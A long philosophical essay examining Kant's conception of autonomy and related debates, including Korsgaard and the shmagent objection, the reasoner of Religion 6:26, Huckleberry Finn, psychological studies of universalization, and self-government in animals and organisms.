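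O'Neill thinks Kant closes the gap by arguing from autonomy to reason. Nothing outside reason could certify its principles, because we would have to ask why we should trust the state, church or expert that certified them. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant says that reason has "no dictatorial authority" and that its verdict is always the agreement of free citizens, each of whom may object. Thinkers identify the principles of reason by disciplining their own thinking, keeping only principles that don't fail when everyone uses them or when they are applied to reasoning itself. O'Neill concludes that the categorical imperative is the supreme principle of all reason, theoretical as well as practical.

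If O'Neill is right, nothing else can take reason's place in self-legislation, because reasoning already consists in autonomous thinking. On her reading, skill at solving problems, such as finding the best move in chess, shows instrumental rationality but does not bring a being partway to autonomy. O'Neill calls this reading tentative and draws much of it from another of Kant's books. It offers no foundation for reason beyond the practice of criticism, so it won't satisfy anyone who wants a proof that reason has authority. But it does explain why Kant would regard reason as a source of self-government instead of another authority imposed on us.

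### Animals, the turnspit and Vaucanson's automaton

Kant's argument covers any being with reason and a will. It leaves out animals because he thinks impulse determines their choices. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:213) he calls such choice "animal choice" and contrasts it with human choice, which impulses affect but do not determine. A hungry dog eats unless a stronger impulse, such as fear, stops it, but a hungry person can leave the food alone because it belongs to someone else. On Kant's account, impulse gives animals no law of their own, though the contemporary Kantian Korsgaard argues that they govern themselves in a different way.

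In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant attacks philosophers who call an action free if its immediate cause lies within the agent. By that standard, a clock is free because it moves its own hands, and so is a projectile in flight. Kant calls this view of freedom a "wretched subterfuge". If a thief's own ideas made him steal, but earlier events produced those ideas, the causes were out of his power by the time he acted, whether they were instincts or thoughts. His freedom would be no better than that of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once someone has wound it up (5:97).

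A few pages later (5:101), Kant says that if time belonged to things as they are in themselves, a human being would be an automaton built and wound up by God, like those of Jacques de Vaucanson. Vaucanson was an eighteenth-century French inventor known for a mechanical duck and a mechanical flute player. Self-consciousness would make the human being a "thinking automaton", but he would be deluded in taking his apparent spontaneity for freedom.

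Both passages are about human beings, and they show that Kant does not think self-movement, inner causes or even self-consciousness is enough for freedom, but not that he thinks having a maker rules it out. He holds that time belongs only to appearances, and says that our being God's creatures therefore makes no difference to our freedom. He also allows that if we knew a man's motives and circumstances perfectly, we could predict his conduct as reliably as an eclipse, and he would still be free. Anyone who argues that machines can't be free because they are determined therefore needs to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to people.

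The thinking automaton is also hard to reconcile with 4:448. If it could deliberate only under the idea of freedom, it would be free for practical purposes according to 4:448, but free only in a comparative sense according to the later passage. Perhaps 4:448 is about which laws a deliberator must accept, and the later passage is about whether she is free in fact. The two would then be consistent, but an observer couldn't tell a free being from a thinking automaton by studying its behavior.

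### Whether the being has to be alive

Kant's definition at 4:446 attributes will to "living beings". Taken biologically, this would exclude software and robots at once, however well they reasoned.

There are good reasons to think Kant does not restrict autonomy to biological organisms. In a note at 5:9, he defines life as a being's capacity to act according to the laws of its faculty of desire, and he defines that faculty as the capacity to bring objects about by representing them. A carpenter who makes a table because she has the idea of a table is alive in this sense. The definition does not include growth, metabolism or reproduction. Kant also attributes a will to God, who has none of these. In arguing from freedom to autonomy, he never uses the premise that the being is alive, and by 4:448 he refers to every rational being that has a will.

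The condition still excludes a device that only derives theorems. Such a device might reason in some sense, but it would have no will unless its representations brought things about as objects of desire. It's also unclear whether Kant would have thought any machine could meet the condition. In the *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (4:544) he says that matter as such is lifeless, because it changes only through external causes, and that the only inner principle of change we know is desire, together with thought. But human bodies are matter too, so the passage doesn't rule out machines unless we already know that machines are nothing but matter. "Living" therefore seems to be a real condition, though it concerns desire and representation rather than biology.

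### Korsgaard's argument and the shmagent

Korsgaard has tried to derive the law from agency itself, without relying on Kant's intelligible world. Her argument starts from self-consciousness. When a woman notices that she wants to shout at her brother, she can step back and ask whether to do it. The desire alone no longer settles whether she will, so she needs a principle that tells her when to treat a desire as a reason. If she had no such principle and did whatever her strongest desire prompted at each moment, nothing would distinguish her from her desires. Korsgaard thinks there would then be a series of events but no agent or action.

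The principle an agent chooses must therefore be general. But if her will is free, nothing outside it can dictate which principle she chooses, and the only remaining constraint is that the principle have the form of a law. Korsgaard says the categorical imperative requires just this. No one can avoid the requirement by refusing to choose, because refusing is also a choice.

The argument shows why a self-conscious being needs principles, but it doesn't by itself show that those principles must be laws for everyone. The lying borrower could have a general policy of making false promises whenever he is short of money. This policy would unify his conduct over time while making an exception of him. Korsgaard answers that reasons are public by nature, and much of the argument's moral content depends on this further claim. She compares the idea of a private reason to that of a private language,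 which Wittgenstein had argued was impossible.

David Enoch's 2006 objection would apply even if all these steps succeeded. Suppose someone proves that a man isn't an agent unless he commits himself to the Moral Law. The man can answer that he is content to be a "shmagent", who does things much as agents do but lacks the commitment that agency requires. Enoch compares this to chess. Trying to checkmate the opponent may be part of what it is to play chess, but that gives a man no reason to try unless he has a reason to play.

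Defenders of Korsgaard reply that agency differs from chess because nobody can stand outside it and decide whether to take part. Luca Ferrero points out that someone who asks whether he has reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons, and so is exercising the capacity he claims to question. Enoch rightly objects that being unable to leave a game does not in itself give anyone a reason to play it. But the defenders' reply still succeeds against someone who demands a reason, since he needs some standard for what would count as one.

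Schafer (2019), in *Kant*, defines constitutivism as the view that a thing's nature explains the fundamental norms that apply to it. Such an explanation may be correct even if it can't persuade someone who rejects the norms. Enoch's objection therefore damages only a more ambitious constitutivism, meant to silence every sceptic. Schafer thinks that Kant, at least in the second *Critique*, had no such ambition, because he held that we learn about practical reason through our consciousness of the Moral Law. Schafer grants that Kant may come closer to this ambition in the *Groundwork*. He also prefers to ground the norms in our nature as rational beings rather than as agents, since reason governs belief as well as action.

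The possibility of shmagents is less of a problem for deciding which beings are autonomous than for converting a sceptic. If shmagents are possible, they lack the commitment that Korsgaard attributes to agents, so the argument doesn't apply to them. But purposeful behaviour then cannot settle whether a being is autonomous, because a shmagent would pursue goals too.

### Frey's objection to pure practical reason

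The Aristotelian philosopher Jennifer Frey thinks it is a mistake to try to derive a law from reason alone. She grants that practical reason is self-conscious and that reasons are in some sense universal. But she argues that practical reason must also be effective, and that it is complete only when people have brought about what they judged good. What they can bring about depends on powers they have as human beings, such as perception, movement and feeling. According to Frey, nobody can know in advance what every rational being can bring about, so nobody can judge that a practical principle holds for all of them.

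Frey takes a comparison from Aristotle, who said that "white" and "straight" mean the same everywhere, but that what is healthy differs for human beings and fish. She thinks "good" is like "healthy". She imagines rational aliens that reproduce by cloning themselves and have no parents, spouses or children. They may have no capacity for family love, and she sees no reason to assume they must form friendships or political societies. We could reason with them about arithmetic, but perhaps not about how to live.

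A Kantian can accept much of this. As O'Neill notes, universalizable principles require the same action only in like cases, and a conditional principle applies only to those who meet its condition. A duty to care for one's children, for example, does not apply to a being that has none. But if the aliens made promises, a maxim of promising falsely would be self-defeating among them for the same reason it is among us.

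Other duties depend more on what a being is like. The universal-law test yields a duty to help others only for beings that sometimes need help. An alien that never needed anything could will a world where no one helps anyone without contradicting itself. Frey is therefore right that a being's nature affects which moral laws the test produces for it. That doesn't show that the Moral Law itself varies, since all these beings could be applying the same test to different circumstances.

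She anticipates this answer and thinks it concedes too much. If the formal principle guides action only once we add facts about a particular kind of creature, she says, it isn't practical on its own, and Kantians must give up either its purity or its claim to be practical. But a principle can need facts to apply to a case without depending on them for its authority. The borrower has to know how lending works to test his maxim, yet that knowledge isn't what makes the result binding on him.

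Frey's question about how a purely formal principle could move anyone is harder to answer. Kant says at 4:461 that human reason cannot explain how pure reason can be practical. Frey's alternative avoids the problem by starting from the ends that human beings pursue as human beings, but it gives up a law that all rational beings share. Her cloned aliens would have a practical reason that need not agree with ours in any respect.

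## Whether an autonomous agent must grasp the Moral Law

In a footnote to *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (6:26), Kant describes a being as rational as any mortal could be. It thinks carefully about how to satisfy as many of its desires as possible, without suspecting that there could be a moral law that commands unconditionally. Kant adds that if we did not find this law within ourselves, no amount of clever reasoning would let us invent it or win our will over to it.

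If a being could reason without grasping the Moral Law, reason alone would not be enough for autonomy. An autonomous agent would also need some grasp of the Moral Law, and we have to decide how much.

### Humanity and personality

Kant attaches the footnote to his list of the predispositions to good in human nature. Animality covers drives that need no reason, such as the drives to stay alive, to have and care for children, and to live with others. Humanity is a self-love that involves comparing ourselves with others, which requires reason. For example, a man who was content with his house becomes unhappy when his neighbour builds a bigger one. Kant thinks this self-love begins as a wish not to be looked down on and grows into a wish to be superior, which leads to envy and ingratitude.

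Personality is the capacity to respect the Moral Law as an incentive that is sufficient by itself. People can misuse animality and humanity, but Kant says that nothing evil can be grafted onto personality. He also says that reason serves other incentives in humanity, and that only personality is rooted in reason that gives laws unconditionally (6:28). A woman who works out which of two jobs would make her happier is using her humanity. If she then turns that job down only because it would involve deceiving customers, she is acting from her personality.

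Kant explains in the footnote why personality needs its own entry. Even if a being has reason, it does not follow that its reason can move its will just by recognizing which maxims are fit to be universal laws. He qualifies this with the words "at least, not so far as we can see".

### Is the footnote a mistake?

Some commentators think Kant should never have written the footnote at 6:26 of the *Religion*. *Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of 'Humanity'* (2013) reconstructs their argument from the work of Allen Wood and finds similar reasoning in Korsgaard. According to this argument, "humanity" in Kant's other works usually means the power to set ends. To set ends and organize them, a being must judge some to be better than others, so it must be aware of standards of value. Kant holds that morality is the foundation of all such standards. Any being that can set ends can therefore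 recognize the Moral Law, and humanity never occurs without personality. If Kant denied this, he would allow that a being could be free from the control of its inclinations without being under the law, which contradicts the third part of the *Groundwork*.

*Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of 'Humanity'* replies that "humanity" has a narrower meaning in the *Religion*, where it involves only instrumental reason. Instrumental reason finds means to ends that desire supplies. A being with only this kind of reason doesn't set its own ends and isn't free, so Kant can say without contradiction that it lacks personality.

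The reply fits the passage at 6:28, but it leaves out a weakness in Wood's argument, which is that a being can compare its ends without using a moral standard. In the second *Critique*, Kant describes a man who leaves in the middle of a fine speech so as not to be late for dinner, and who turns away a beggar he would normally enjoy helping, because he has just enough money for the theatre. The man asks only how strong each pleasure will be, how long it will last and how easily he can get it. Kant compares him to someone who needs gold to spend and doesn't care whether it came from a mountain or from river sand. The man ranks very different ends on a single scale without using the Moral Law.

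But besides finding means, the being in the footnote works out which combination of satisfactions would be greatest, and one might call that setting an end. Whether it sets ends in the sense that implies freedom depends on whether it could ever reject satisfaction as its standard for choosing, and nothing in Kant's description suggests that it could.

In the reply, Kant's qualification is also a point about knowledge. We might be mistaken in regarding ourselves as free, so what we take to be setting our own ends could be the working of an elaborate turnspit. On this reading, the footnote reminds us that human beings might themselves be reasoners of this kind, although it would be irrational for any of us to believe it.

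### Acting for reasons without the law

Christoph Hanisch, who took part in the *Philosophia* exchange, holds that nobody could act for reasons without the categorical imperative. He compares it to the oxygen in a house fire that a small child starts with matches. Nobody would cite the oxygen as the explanation, but there would have been no fire without it. Similarly, he thinks considerations count as reasons only if they have some internal consistency, which the imperative demands.

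Kleingeld argues that, on Kant's view, agents could still act for reasons without the Moral Law, but none of their actions would be morally good or evil. Kant's prudent merchant treats his customers honestly because it is good for business, so he reasons from a maxim of self-interest. People can even reason from evil maxims, and what they do is still action. In his lectures on natural law, given at the time of the *Groundwork*, Kant also said that without freedom human beings could do through reason what animals do through instinct.

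The *Religion* supports her. Kant says that to call a man evil is to say that he is conscious of the Moral Law and has nevertheless made room in his maxim for departures from it. Even the most wicked person doesn't renounce the law like a rebel. He accepts both the law and self-love, but makes his obedience to the law conditional on self-love. The reasoner of 6:26 couldn't do this, because it is unaware of the law. If it cheated a business partner, we could take precautions against it, but by Kant's standard it would have done nothing evil.

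Hanisch offers his proposal as a contribution to contemporary theory of action, and Kleingeld does not claim to refute it on those terms. If Hanisch were right, anything that acted for reasons would already have some grasp of the Moral Law, so we would not need to ask separately whether an agent grasps it. On Kant's view we do need to ask, because a being may plan, explain its choices and correct its mistakes, yet still be outside morality altogether.

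### The gallows and the fact of reason

Kant also thinks that human beings learn of their own freedom by grasping the law. In his example (5:30), a man claims that he cannot resist a certain passion when its object and the opportunity are at hand. Kant asks whether he could resist if he would be hanged on a gallows in front of the house as soon as he had satisfied it. Obviously he could. Now suppose that his ruler threatens him with the same death unless he gives false evidence against an honest man. He may not be able to say whether he would refuse, but he will admit without hesitation that he could. Kant says that the man judges he can refuse because he is aware that he ought to, and so recognizes in himself a freedom that he would otherwise never have known about.

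The reasoner of 6:26 would handle the first part as well as anyone, because fear of death outweighs the passion. In the second part it would have no reason to consider refusing, unless refusing got it something it wanted. Together, the two parts therefore distinguish humanity from personality more clearly than the definitions do.

Kant calls our consciousness of the law a "fact of reason" (5:31) because we cannot derive it from anything we knew beforehand, such as our freedom. We become aware of the law directly when we form a maxim, by noticing the necessity with which reason prescribes it. We become aware of basic theoretical principles in much the same way. This account replaced the argument from freedom in the *Groundwork*.

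One could object that the man may be wrong, since his upbringing could have left him with a strong sense that he ought to refuse and a false belief that he can. Many readers have also thought that Kant's appeal to a fact is the kind of dogmatism he had criticized in other philosophers. Bondarchuk (2018), in *Self-Consciousness in Kant's Moral Philosophy*, defends him against that charge by appealing to a kind of self-consciousness that differs from observing oneself. Someone adding up a column of figures knows that she is adding through doing it, without having to watch herself and draw a conclusion. Bondarchuk argues that autonomous agency involves the same kind of awareness, so an agent who exercises it must be at least implicitly conscious of her autonomy. This awareness consists in choosing principles for their fitness to be universal laws. It is therefore the same thing as the fact of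 reason, and nobody can use it as an independent premise to prove the law.

This explains why Kant gave up looking for a proof. It doesn't answer someone who suspects that the consciousness itself is an illusion, but Kant seems to have thought an answer was neither possible nor necessary. If Bondarchuk is right, any other candidate for autonomy must also be conscious, at least implicitly, of choosing its maxims by that standard, and merely containing a mechanism that screens them isn't enough.

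### Stating the law, using it and conforming to it

We could require a candidate for autonomy to state the Moral Law, to grasp it tacitly, or only to act in conformity with it.

Requiring an autonomous agent to be able to state the Moral Law would be asking too much. Kant published his first formulation in 1785, and he did not think that people had lacked autonomy until then. When a reviewer complained that the *Groundwork* contained only a new formula, not a new principle of morality, Kant replied in the second *Critique* that nobody would want to invent morality, as if the world had never known what duty is. In a preface to the *Religion*, he says that readers need only common morality to understand the book, and that its distinction between good conduct and a good disposition already appears, in different words, in children's lessons and sermons.

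Conformity to the law isn't enough either. Kant says that a man of good morals and a morally good man may behave in exactly the same way. The first obeys the letter of the law and the second its spirit, because for him the law is a sufficient incentive. When a person needs some other incentive to do what is right, such as ambition or even sympathy, that incentive agrees with the law only by accident and could just as easily lead him to break it. This comparison concerns motive, though, and the man who keeps to the letter still knows the law. A being could also conform without knowing that there was a law, in which case it would be acting well by our standard rather than its own.

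An agent can be autonomous without conforming to the Moral Law. Kant's borrower, who falsely promises to repay a loan, is autonomous because he can recognize that he is breaching that law.

Kant attributes a tacit grasp of the moral law to ordinary people. At 4:403–404 he says that common human reason does not think of the principle in its abstract form but uses it as a standard, and can thereby tell good from bad in every case that comes up. He adds that a philosopher, like Socrates, only draws people's attention to a principle they already have. In the second *Critique*, Kant claims that the most ordinary mind can distinguish "without instruction" which maxims are fit to be laws. His example is a man whose maxim is to increase his fortune by every safe means. The man holds a deposit whose owner has died, and nobody else has a record of it. He asks himself whether everyone could be allowed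 to deny a deposit that no one can prove, and he sees at once that there would then be no deposits.

A tacit grasp of the Moral Law is partly like a child's grasp of grammar. A child who says "she went" and laughs at "she goed" uses a rule about English verbs that she could not state, and applies it to sentences she has never heard. But a person can treat grammar as a local convention and drop it when she moves abroad, while someone who tacitly grasps the Moral Law treats it as binding whether or not he wants what it requires. The usual sign of this is that he reproaches himself. Kant says that people, through reason, still measure their maxims against what a pure will would choose, whatever their inclinations.

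The reference to Socrates suggests that tacit grasp must also be something a being could in principle make explicit to itself, even if it never does. If a person already holds a principle, she can recognize it as the one she has been using when someone draws her attention to it. But when she learns the chemical laws that her digestion follows, she doesn't recognize them as a standard she was applying.

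Autonomy is also a capacity, so a being can have it without exercising it at the moment, as a sleeping person does. The reasoner of 6:26, by contrast, lacks the predisposition and not just the occasion to exercise it, and on Kant's account no further reasoning would supply that predisposition.

### Respect for the law

For Kant, a human being who grasps the Moral Law is also moved by it. In the *Religion* he calls respect inseparable from the idea of the law, and says that the two together are personality itself. Schaab explains that respect has to be a feeling because human inclinations rest on feeling, and only another feeling can oppose them. But if respect were an ordinary feeling, it would depend on the person's constitution and circumstances, and the will would get its principle from outside itself. Kant concludes that reason alone must produce respect (5:76).

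Kant's account in the second *Critique* begins with humiliation. People tend to treat their own wishes as if they were laws for everyone, and a person who compares herself honestly with the Moral Law is pained to find that she has no right to. But she also esteems the law because it comes from her own reason, and this esteem motivates her to obey it. Kant illustrates this by saying that his mind bows to a humble, ordinary man in whom he sees more integrity than in himself, whether he wants it to or not and however high he holds his head.

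A perfect will, such as God's, has no inclinations to resist and no self-conceit to strike down, so a non-human agent would need respect for the law only if something in it could oppose the law. Dieter Schönecker argues that practical reason cannot be artificial because machines lack moral feeling. For this argument to work, he has to show that machines would need that feeling as humans do.

Respect also helps explain people who seem to know right from wrong but not to care. A swindler could apply the false-promise test as accurately as a philosophy student and feel nothing. Kant says in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:400) that no human being entirely lacks moral feeling, and that anyone who did would be morally dead. If there are such people, they can apply the test but do not grasp the law in the sense that matters for autonomy, because the test's result is only information to them.

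### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Like his neighbours, Huck believes that Jim is Miss Watson's rightful property and that helping him is theft. He sets out to give Jim up, but when he meets two men looking for runaway slaves, he can't do it. He lies to protect Jim and then despises himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

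Philosophers use the case to ask what gives a right action moral worth, that is, what makes it a credit to the person who does it. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), argues that Huck deserves praise. On the river he has come to see Jim as a person with hopes and fears like his own, and he responds to this even though the principles he professes have no place for it. Jim's being a person is what makes it right to help him. Arpaly thinks Huck needs only to act for the reasons that make his action right, not to know that it is right.

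Defenders of acting from duty think this leaves too much to chance. In Barbara Herman's 1981 example, a sympathetic person sees someone struggling late at night with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum. She helps out of sympathy and unwittingly assists a thief. Herman argues that sympathy moves people to help whether or not helping is right, so when it does produce a right action, this is luck. Zoë Johnson King, in *Accidentally Doing the Right Thing* (2020), makes a similar criticism of views like Arpaly's. She argues that someone who responds to a feature that makes an action right, but has no idea that it does so, does the right thing by accident.

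Herman's example is a stronger objection to bare sympathy than to Huck as Arpaly describes him. Someone who responds to Jim as a person would not be equally ready to help Jim's captors, so Huck's motive leads fairly reliably to the right action. But Johnson King is right that Huck does not set out to do what is right, and in fact does it despite setting out not to.

A Kantian could say that Huck grasps the Moral Law tacitly. On this view, he already uses the principle that one must treat persons as ends, and what he calls his conscience is only the opinion of slave-owning Missouri. This reading is hard to reconcile with Kant's confidence in ordinary judgement. If people can always tell right from wrong without instruction, it is hard to see why Huck gets it so wrong when he thinks about the question directly. Perhaps he never tests his maxim and takes his neighbours' rule as given, which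 would be the everyday kind of heteronomy Kant complained about. Huck also doesn't yet meet the condition that a person be able to recognize the principle as his own, though he might have soon done so with the help of an honest friend.

Huck can be autonomous whether or not his action has moral worth, because moral worth is a property of single actions and autonomy is a property of the agent. He agonizes over what he ought to do, assumes that it binds him whatever he feels, and condemns himself for falling short. So he has the capacity for autonomy even on the view of those who deny that his action has moral worth. If Arpaly is right, a being with no idea of duty might sometimes earn moral credit, but it would not follow that the being gave itself a law.

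### Experiments on universalization

Kant's claim that ordinary people apply the principle without formulating it is partly psychological, and psychologists have begun to test something close to it. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people sometimes decide whether an action is permissible by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. This differs from asking what would happen if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone already feels free to become one, and no harm results because few people want to.

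They concentrated on what they call threshold problems, in which an action harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everybody if many do. These cases separate universalization from a concern with actual consequences, since one more person's action does no damage. In their first study, participants read about several kinds of wrongdoing and said which of four explanations were convincing. In 77% of responses about threshold problems such as overfishing, participants accepted the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it. They accepted that the action was unfair in 32% of responses, that it had harmed someone in 20%, and that the person could have helped more people in 9%.

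This study shows that people recognize the reasoning when they see it, but not that they use it. Participants also accepted it fairly readily. For cases of direct harm, such as hitting someone, 52% of responses accepted the same explanation, although 90% accepted the simpler one that the action had harmed someone.

The later studies did not offer participants an explanation to choose. Participants read about a lake where 20 holidaymakers fish sustainably until a more powerful hook comes on the market. If fewer than three of them use it, nothing bad happens. If more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook, and the researchers varied how many of the others would also like to. They made it clear that the others would not use it, and excluded participants who did not accept this. The number of interested people therefore did not change the effects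 of John using the hook, and mattered only to someone imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to use it.

Levine and colleagues express their prediction in a formula:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

Here U(0) is how well things go overall if nobody uses the hook, and U(nᵢ) is how well they go if everyone interested does. τ sets how strongly the difference affects judgement, and β sets whether people lean towards approval or disapproval when there is no difference. Suppose τ is 1 and β is 0. If the two outcomes are equally good, the chance that someone finds John's action acceptable is 50%. If general use would make things two units worse, the chance falls to about 12%.

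If people care only about actual outcomes or existing rules, the number of interested people shouldn't affect their judgement of John. If they fear that everyone interested will eventually act, they should object most when John might decide whether the fish survive, between three and seven users, and much less once the fish would be lost anyway. Levine and colleagues report that this part of the fishing study ruled out all of these rival explanations, and that a further version ruled out the idea that people were following what others thought wrong. They conclude that many adults universalize spontaneously. They also tested children aged 4 to 11, and according to MIT News found the same reasoning in children as young as 4. This conflicts with the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's view that universalization appears only in adults, and usually only after philosophical training.

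Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, reviews evidence for three kinds of reasoning based on agreement: universalization, imagining what people would agree to if they could negotiate, and asking what "we" should do together. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) argues that universalization is probably slow and deliberate, because working out how a hypothetical world would go takes a good deal of information. If so, universalization is unlike the compass that Kant's ordinary person consults at once.

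Economists have found traces of universalizing in behaviour as well as in judgement. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) shows that several known results are easier to explain if we assume that players universalize as well as care about each other's payoffs. It also cites an estimate by van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), in which a model with both concerns explained people's choices better than a model with either one alone.

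These findings make it more plausible that people can apply a universalizing principle they have never stated to cases they have never met, and from an early age. They support treating tacit grasp as a real psychological condition. It is less clear how far the principle is Kant's. The formula compares how well two worlds go, while Kant looks for a contradiction in what a person wills, and Levine and colleagues note that rule utilitarians also ask what would happen if everyone followed a rule. The two tests can give different results. In the fishing study, John may use the hook if only one other person wants it, whereas Kant would hardly excuse the lying borrower on learning that few other people were short of money. The researchers also do not claim that universalization is the only or the main way people judge. They think it would be odd to explain why robbery is wrong by asking what would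 happen if everyone did it.

The experiments provide even less evidence about authority. Participants judged John, and they would have lost nothing themselves by giving up the hook. The economic models treat a concern for universalization as one weight among others, so enough money could outweigh it, but no amount of money is supposed to outweigh Kant's law. A model of choices cannot show whether a player refused the money because of the law or because she would have disliked herself for taking it. The same limit applies to tests of whether language models follow principles. To find tacit grasp in Kant's sense, we would need evidence that a being considers itself bound by the result of the universalization test even when it wants something else. For human beings, we mostly rely on our own case for that evidence.

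## Self-government without reason in animals and organisms

Kantians have found two kinds of self-government in beings without reason. Korsgaard argues that an animal's instincts are the laws of its own nature, so in a sense the animal governs itself. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant describes plants and animals as organizing themselves. If either amounted to giving oneself a law, autonomy would not require reason.

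### The tiger and the deer

Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, takes from Kant the idea that every action combines an incentive with a principle. An incentive is a representation that already shows its object as attractive or repellent in a particular way, such as food or a threat. The principle, which in an animal is an instinct, determines how the agent responds to the incentive. If a man's principle is to help people in need, a stranger's trouble gives him an incentive to help.

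Korsgaard (2011), in *Interacting with Animals*, describes a tiger who stands downwind of her prey. If the prey is a deer, the tiger sees it as something to hunt, and her instinct connects seeing prey with stalking it. She circles until the wind blows from the deer towards her, then crouches in the grass and charges.

Korsgaard would count a tiger's stalking a deer as an action rather than a mere reaction. The smell of a pie can make a man's mouth water and can also bring him to the kitchen, but only going to the kitchen is an action, because he takes the smell to make going there appropriate. The tiger's mouth may water too, but when she stalks the deer, she has what Korsgaard calls a "primitively normative response", an automatic sense that the deer calls for stalking. Korsgaard admits that it is hard to say exactly how action differs from reaction in a creature that doesn't think about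 reasons.

The tiger also adjusts what she does. She has to keep track of her own position relative to the deer, which Korsgaard regards as a rudimentary kind of self-consciousness. She can learn from a failed hunt, just as a puppy that has met a porcupine sees porcupines differently afterwards. Korsgaard applies the word "instinct" to learned connections as well as inborn ones, so her account doesn't depend on how much of the tiger's technique is inherited. And if the deer gets away, the tiger has failed at what she was doing, which isn't true of a boulder that rolls past a deer.

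In *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals*, Kohler (2021) explains why Korsgaard attributes a degree of autonomy to animals in *Self-Constitution* (2009). The sight of a deer moves a tiger only through her instincts, and because those instincts belong to her nature as a tiger, the movement is her own. If the sight moved her legs directly, her perceptions would control her.

A tiger doesn't choose her instincts. Kohler says that on Korsgaard's view animals can choose means but not ends. The tiger can pick one hiding place over another, but she has no control over what makes hiding worthwhile. Korsgaard compares instinct to a lens. The tiger's hunger makes her see a deer as food, even if she doesn't know that she is hungry.

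A human hunter aiming at a deer knows that she wants to shoot it, so she can ask whether she should, and lower her rifle if she decides she shouldn't. A tiger breaks off a hunt only when another instinct is stronger. Korsgaard thinks that people who overlook this difference get confused about free will.

Greater intelligence would not give the tiger reason. Korsgaard uses "intelligence" for the ability to understand causes and effects in the world, and "reason" for the ability to examine our own motives and ask whether they justify what we are about to do. A tiger could become much better at predicting what deer will do without ever asking whether hunger is a good enough reason to kill one. Korsgaard treats it as an empirical question whether any nonhuman animal can ask if its motives justify its actions. She mentions Koko the gorilla and Alex the parrot, who learned to express the idea "I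 want" and so may have been aware of their own desires. But a parrot can know that it wants a nut without asking whether to act on that desire.

In a 1786 essay on the beginnings of human history, Kant imagined how human beings first went beyond instinct. In Korsgaard's retelling, instinct draws Eve to pears. She notices that apples are similar and decides to try one, making the first human choice that instinct does not govern.

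### What animals lack, and what we owe them

Korsgaard uses the word "autonomous" inconsistently. *Self-Constitution* attributes a degree of autonomy to animals, but *Interacting with Animals* uses the word to mean governing oneself by laws one makes for oneself, and elsewhere Korsgaard writes that the other animals "are not autonomous". Her view of what animals can do seems much the same throughout. The tiger is autonomous if the word means only that her movements come from her own nature, but not if it means that she gives herself a law.

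Kohler finds Korsgaard's account of animal action convincing but doubts that many Kantians would accept it, because it replaces Kant's sharp division between rational action and mere behaviour with a difference of degree. He would go further than Korsgaard and count some movements of creatures that don't perceive anything as actions, following the philosopher Tyler Burge. Kohler is right that action comes in degrees on Korsgaard's account. But it doesn't follow that self-legislation does, since she treats the ability to assess one's own grounds as a distinct capacity, even if it evolved gradually.

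Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, relies on this distinction when she criticizes scientists who see the rudiments of morality in the altruism of our nearest animal relatives. An ape that shares its food may be doing what a generous person does, but she thinks apes lack our capacity to do something because we think we ought to. She speculates that this capacity began when our ancestors internalized their instincts for dominance. If so, instinct helped produce a capacity that can overrule it.

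It follows that the tiger has no obligations and nobody can reproach her for killing the deer. Kant also concluded that we have no obligations to her. At 6:442 he argues that we can have obligations only to a being whose will can morally constrain us. He condemned people who shoot a dog once it is too old to be useful, but he thought they violate a duty to themselves. Korsgaard rejects this conclusion. She argues that when people treat their own ends as worth pursuing, they value themselves as beings for whom things can go well or badly, and the tiger is such a being too. If she is right, we can have duties to an animal without first showing that it is autonomous.

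Korsgaard also attributes more to animals than Kant did. Hutton (2019), in *Normativity and Representation in Kant's Theory of Cognition*, argues that Kant thought animals could represent objects even though their mental activity is purely associative and not governed by norms. On that reading, seeing the deer makes the tiger think of hunting, as thunder makes us expect rain, without any sense that hunting is appropriate. Korsgaard's addition of this sense is plausible, since a tiger that springs too soon has made a mistake. But the mistake is about how to catch deer, and the tiger has no standard for judging whether to hunt them.

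### The organism and the watch

Kant's discussion of organisms starts with a tree (5:371–372). A tree produces other trees of its species. It also produces itself, because it grows by converting what it absorbs into its own kind of material. And its parts keep one another alive. The tree grows its leaves, but it would die if it were repeatedly stripped of them. Kant calls such a thing a natural purpose, and says provisionally that it is both cause and effect of itself.

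Kant compares an organism with a watch (5:374). The parts of a watch also exist for the sake of one another, since the spring is there to drive the wheels. But no wheel produces another. A watchmaker produced them all, guided by his idea of the whole watch. A watch therefore can't make other watches, replace a missing part or repair itself, all of which we can expect of living things. Kant says that a machine has only the power to move, while an organism has a formative power, which it passes on to the materials it takes in.

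The watch gets its organization from its maker, while the tree's organization seems to come from the tree itself. Kant still stops short of saying that the tree is a law to itself, because he doesn't claim to know that there are purposes in the tree at all.

For Kant, a purpose is something that exists because of an idea of it, as a carpenter's table does. We don't observe such an idea behind a tree, but we can't see how mechanical laws alone could produce the tree. *The Philosophy of the Future* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2022) quotes a passage in which Kant says it would be absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by natural laws (5:400). Kant adds that it would be presumptuous to claim that nature contains no such explanation, since it may only be hidden from us.

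Kant concludes that the idea of a natural purpose is regulative, meaning that it guides our investigation and does not describe what we have found. A botanist who notices fine hairs on a leaf asks what they are for. She may discover that they slow water loss, and can then study the physical process involved. Her question was useful even if neither the plant nor a designer intended the hairs to save water. Kant says that we make such judgements by a remote analogy with our own purposes, and that strictly speaking the organization of nature resembles no kind of causality we know (5:375).

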